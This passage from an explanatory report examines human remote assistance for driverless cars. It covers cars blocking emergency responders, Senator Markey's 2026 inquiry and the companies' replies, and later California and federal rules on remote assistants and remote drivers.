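In at most 63 of the stoppage events in San Francisco, the car did not resume driving and someone retrieved it manually. Waymo's count includes some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo also knew of two cars that first responders had switched out of automated driving and moved themselves.

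Those responders may have had trouble reaching the company. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that at least once, a 911 operator waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. The hotline's staff may not be the people who advise the cars, but a city-wide emergency increases the workload of both groups at the same time.

The best-documented case of a responder moving a car comes from the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, which killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. An emergency medical services commander told city committees that about eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, the Austin Chronicle reported. According to Axios, the car had been picking up a passenger nearby and got stuck sideways across the road while trying to make a U-turn.

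Before driving the car away, the officer scanned a code on its side with a phone to reach Waymo's staff. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. A spokesperson for the county's emergency medical services said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car had "briefly" interfered with one ambulance's access.

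Three minutes is quick for clearing a stalled vehicle, but it is a long delay for an ambulance on its way to people with gunshot wounds. Waymo's staff could help the officer take over but could not steer the car, because they are limited to giving advice. If advice doesn't help the car find a safe way forward, someone at the scene has to move it. Remote driving might have cleared the street sooner, though steering through a delayed video feed would have been dangerous in a street full of people running from a shooting. Waymo's choice is defensible, but it relies on police officers and firefighters to do some of the company's work when they are busiest. Smith describes first responders in cities such as Austin and San Francisco as "effectively subsidizing" the industry.

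Regulators have begun to treat these cases as a pattern. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas announced rules in June requiring robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan. On 8 July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. The letter describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Morrison addressed the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target.

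*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the city's July traffic jams, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes November's freeway ban. Remote assistants do not appear in either account.

### Help after the Santa Monica collision

Remote help worked better after an empty Waymo car hit a girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue near her school and run into the road between two vehicles. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and the Waymo car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need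 an ambulance to hospital.

The NTSB does not describe any remote involvement before the impact, and the girl appeared too soon before the collision for an assistant to have answered a question. Afterwards there was time for an assistant to act, and because the car was empty, somebody outside it had to call for help. The assistant's directions were enough to clear the lane because this car, unlike the one in Austin, could still drive itself.

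## What did Senator Markey's inquiry find, and had the companies hidden the human role?

Markey opened his inquiry on 3 February 2026, three weeks after a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. He sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Most were about the staff and their working conditions, including where they work, what licences they hold and how the companies train them. He also asked how often the cars request help, how often the answer changes a car's driving plan, and which crashes or near misses remote assistance had contributed to.

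Markey also asked whether any of the staff worked abroad. In his announcement, carried by Capitol Releases (2026), he set a deadline of 17 February and warned about a hostile takeover of an overseas centre. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars the day after the announcement. Under Markey's questioning, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that the company had remote assistants in the Philippines.

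Waymo and Aurora replied in writing on the day of the deadline. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox followed on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on 31 March, with five findings:

1. No company would disclose how often its remote assistants help its cars.
2. Only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas.
3. Only at Waymo does a substantial share of them lack a US driving licence.
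4. Latency varies between companies, which indicates that each decides for itself how much delay is safe.
5. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the school bus case casts doubt on this.

The Waymo staff without US licences are the staff in the Philippines, so two of the five findings rest on the same fact.

### The number nobody gave

The companies avoided the question about frequency in different ways. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers. Interiano wrote for Aurora that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that a figure could mislead because the industry has no standard way of counting. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. But it did not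 disclose the total number of interactions, so the drop suggests that its software has become better at getting around obstacles, not necessarily that it needs help less often.

McNamara, writing for Waymo, withheld the request rate, the ratio of assistants to vehicles, the internal procedures and the record of incidents. He argued that disclosing any of these would help competitors, and that disclosing the procedures and incident records would also create a national security risk. He added that Markey might publish the letter without legal protection for trade secrets.

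These grounds are reasonable for withholding the procedures, which could help an intruder as well as a competitor. They are weaker for the staffing ratio, which can be estimated from two numbers in the same letter. They are also weak for the request rate, because Hubbard could already use data held by California's regulator to calculate how often Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance there, with no obvious harm to the company.

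Some of the companies offered to say more in private. Aurora proposed a briefing that would protect its information, Tesla offered to discuss alternatives, and McNamara said Waymo was willing to keep talking to Markey's office. The office's report does not mention these offers. A private briefing would not have met Markey's main demand, which was to inform the public, but he might have learned from it whether his suspicions about the request rate were right.

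Waymo's refusal to list incidents is harder to defend. Only Motional directly answered whether remote assistance had ever contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars, and it said no. Waymo declined to answer, five weeks after the school bus case. It may not have considered an illegal pass without a collision to be a near miss. Even so, Markey had asked about such events, and the public learned the details of the remote assistant's wrong answer from the NTSB in March rather than from Waymo's reply. McNamara points out that Waymo does not redact the narratives in its collision reports to NHTSA. That is to the company's credit, but those reports don't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything.

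### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla was the only company to tell Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. Its letter calls this a last resort. A remote assistant can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the automated system grants access. Elsewhere the letter is stricter and requires the car to be stationary first. The system also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any command.

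Tesla says it uses remote driving to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Remote driving might have helped with the Waymo car that blocked the ambulance in Austin, and its low speed limit makes it less dangerous to steer through a delayed video feed.

Tesla separately lists a "nudge", a short movement forwards or backwards at low speed, among its staff's ordinary commands. This resembles Waymo's 2 mph tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder. Neither company counts such movements as remote driving. McNamara says that Waymo, in contrast to other US and Chinese companies, has never used teleoperation.

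Tesla gave no figures for how often its staff assist or drive cars remotely. Markey's office calls this omission especially concerning, and it is the office's strongest complaint. If staff used a last resort every day, it would be a routine part of the service, and without figures nobody outside the company can tell how rare the "rare cases" in Tesla's letter are.

### How well the findings hold up

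Markey's office reasons that if remote assistants help often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention". But every company refused to disclose how often the assistants help, so a car might need help on every trip or once a month. Yet the title of the office's report refers to the industry's "reliance" on remote assistants without that condition.

The companies' silence about how often their vehicles request help may be some evidence of high rates, since a company with a low rate would want to advertise it. But all seven stayed silent, including the one with the lowest rate, so other motives must also play a part. For example, a company might fear that rivals would count requests more narrowly and appear to need less help.

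Under the companies' plans for lost connections, a car that cannot reach a remote assistant in time typically pulls over. The office takes this as a concession that the car depends on timely human help. The car does need help to continue some trips, but if it can pull over safely by itself, it does not need a person to avoid a crash. The office's better point is that the plans assume the car can reach a safe place unaided. During the San Francisco power cut, some of Waymo's cars instead waited at junctions for answers.

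On the school bus case, the office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB, which the office cites, had already placed the assistant in Michigan, so a missing US licence is unlikely, and nothing in its account indicates a slow connection. The two questions suggest that overseas staffing was a cause, but it did not cause this error.

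The office's remaining question, why the car followed the unsafe advice, is the important one. Zoox had assured Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". McNamara made a weaker promise, that Waymo's system can refuse guidance it judges unsafe. The Austin case doesn't contradict that promise, but it shows how little protection it gives when the system misjudges. Not every company gave the assurance in writing, although the fifth finding implies that they all did. In its letter, Tesla promised only that remote actions stay within a "safety envelope" of limits and checks.

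In a letter to NHTSA on the day the report came out, Markey (2026) was more measured, conceding that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. His case for regulation needs only evidence that companies set their own standards for work that can affect safety, and their replies show that they do. It does not depend on the claim that the companies rely heavily on remote assistants.

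### Had the companies hidden it?

The companies had published a good deal about the human role before the inquiry, though Markey's office may be right that it was "generally unknown to the public." Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019. Zoox released a safety report in 2024, along with an article and videos that show its remote staff's tools. Waymo published its explainer the same year.

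Markey's staff also knew about the human role. Aurora says it briefed them in October 2025 on how its remote assistants work and how it trains them. In April 2024, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked NHTSA for latency requirements for remote operators, according to a Verge article copied on techyes. The table sorts the main facts by when they became public.

| Fact | Status |
|---|---|
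| People advise Waymo's cars remotely | Public since 2024 at the latest |
| Aurora and Zoox use remote assistants | Public before 2026 |
| Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines | Disclosed on 4 February 2026 |
| Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty, and about half its assistants are abroad | Disclosed on 17 February 2026 |
| Waymo has a 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car | Disclosed on 17 February 2026 |
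| How often any company's cars request help | Withheld |
| How often the answers change a Waymo car's driving plan | Withheld |
| Waymo's full record of incidents involving remote assistance | Withheld |

The companies had not hidden that they used remote assistance, and Waymo had made videos about it. But readers of Waymo's explainer could not have judged the scale of the work, and they still cannot judge how much the cars depend on it. The charge of secrecy is fair on those two points.

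Headlines after the hearing blurred this distinction. Futurism's began "It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention", presenting the role as a discovery although Waymo had described it two years earlier. CleanTechnica's paired "Fully Autonomous" with "Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines". When Markey's report came out, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described "a small army of human overseers" behind the industry's vehicles. "Overseers" is misleading for Waymo, whose assistants do not watch the cars between requests. It fits Zoox somewhat better, since Zoox says its remote staff monitor the fleet, but they guide a car only when it requests help.

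In answering the outcry, Miller and *The Autopian* were right to object to the idea that a person in Manila might be steering the car. They dealt less well with the missing figure for how often the cars request help, because advice can matter a great deal even if the adviser never touches the controls.

### What has changed since

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance, but the agency has apparently not replied publicly. In March, his office said he would "soon" introduce a bill on where remote assistants may work, their qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He had apparently not introduced it by early December.

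Other federal proposals deal with related problems:

- The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, before the inquiry, would make companies report miles driven and unplanned stoppages. It would not necessarily reveal the requests that cars send while still moving.
- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).
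- The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. NHTSA has also asked for comments on its wider framework for the industry. In NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), an association of city transport officials urged it to consider first responders.

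California went further on 28 April, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued binding regulations that cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing and training among the requirements. Remote assistants must also be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV told the committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can continue to advise cars in California.

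The regulations require companies to report an "immobilization" only if someone must retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A stoppage does not count if the car starts moving again after a remote assistant's advice. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, this definition would have left out over 96 per cent of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages. The new data will therefore show where remote assistance failed, but they will not measure how often the cars needed it.

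A California bill, SB 1246, originally went much further. The May version required remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a California licence, and it set a minimum of one remote assistant or driver for every five robotaxis. Waymo probably had 950 to 1,600 cars moving at any moment in February, so that ratio would have required 190 to 320 people on duty instead of 70. The bill also called for monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff exercised control. Its sponsor, the Service Employees International Union, argued that the new jobs should be in the United States because driverless cars replace American drivers.

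The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis, *SB 1246* (2026), recommended removing the ratio and the licence rule for remote assistants. The committee argued that assistants do not perform the driving task and that requiring a California licence would exclude Americans from other states. On the ratio, it cited Bogg and Birrell, who found that five to seven vehicles is the best number for one person to supervise. But they tested continuous monitoring, which Waymo's assistants do not do, so their research is a poor basis for setting the ratio. By July, the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) included neither the ratio nor the monthly counts.

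The governor signed the narrower bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), still contains a finding that people "providing remote input" to cars must be in the United States. The binding section applies only to remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law adopts the distinction between assisting and driving that Koopman disputes, and it does not affect Waymo's centres in the Philippines. Tesla's remote drivers already work in the United States, so the location rule would not require moving any of the staff the seven companies described to Markey.

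Other parts of the law respond to the power cut. Companies must have enough remote staff to respond "immediately" to requests for support, unless a wider network failure prevents it. They must also warn local authorities when a failure affects much of their fleet and send technicians to cars that they cannot recover remotely. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after they request a technician. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* had promoted the bill by saying that the power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, but that was the number of stoppages, which involved 829 cars.

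Congress could still override state rules like these. A draft House bill would bar states and local governments from regulating vehicles if NHTSA has a safety case on file for their automated driving systems, meaning a structured argument that the systems are safe. Smart Cities Dive reports that the draft might allow rules on vehicles already in use, and that similar bills from its sponsors failed in 2017, 2020 and 2021.
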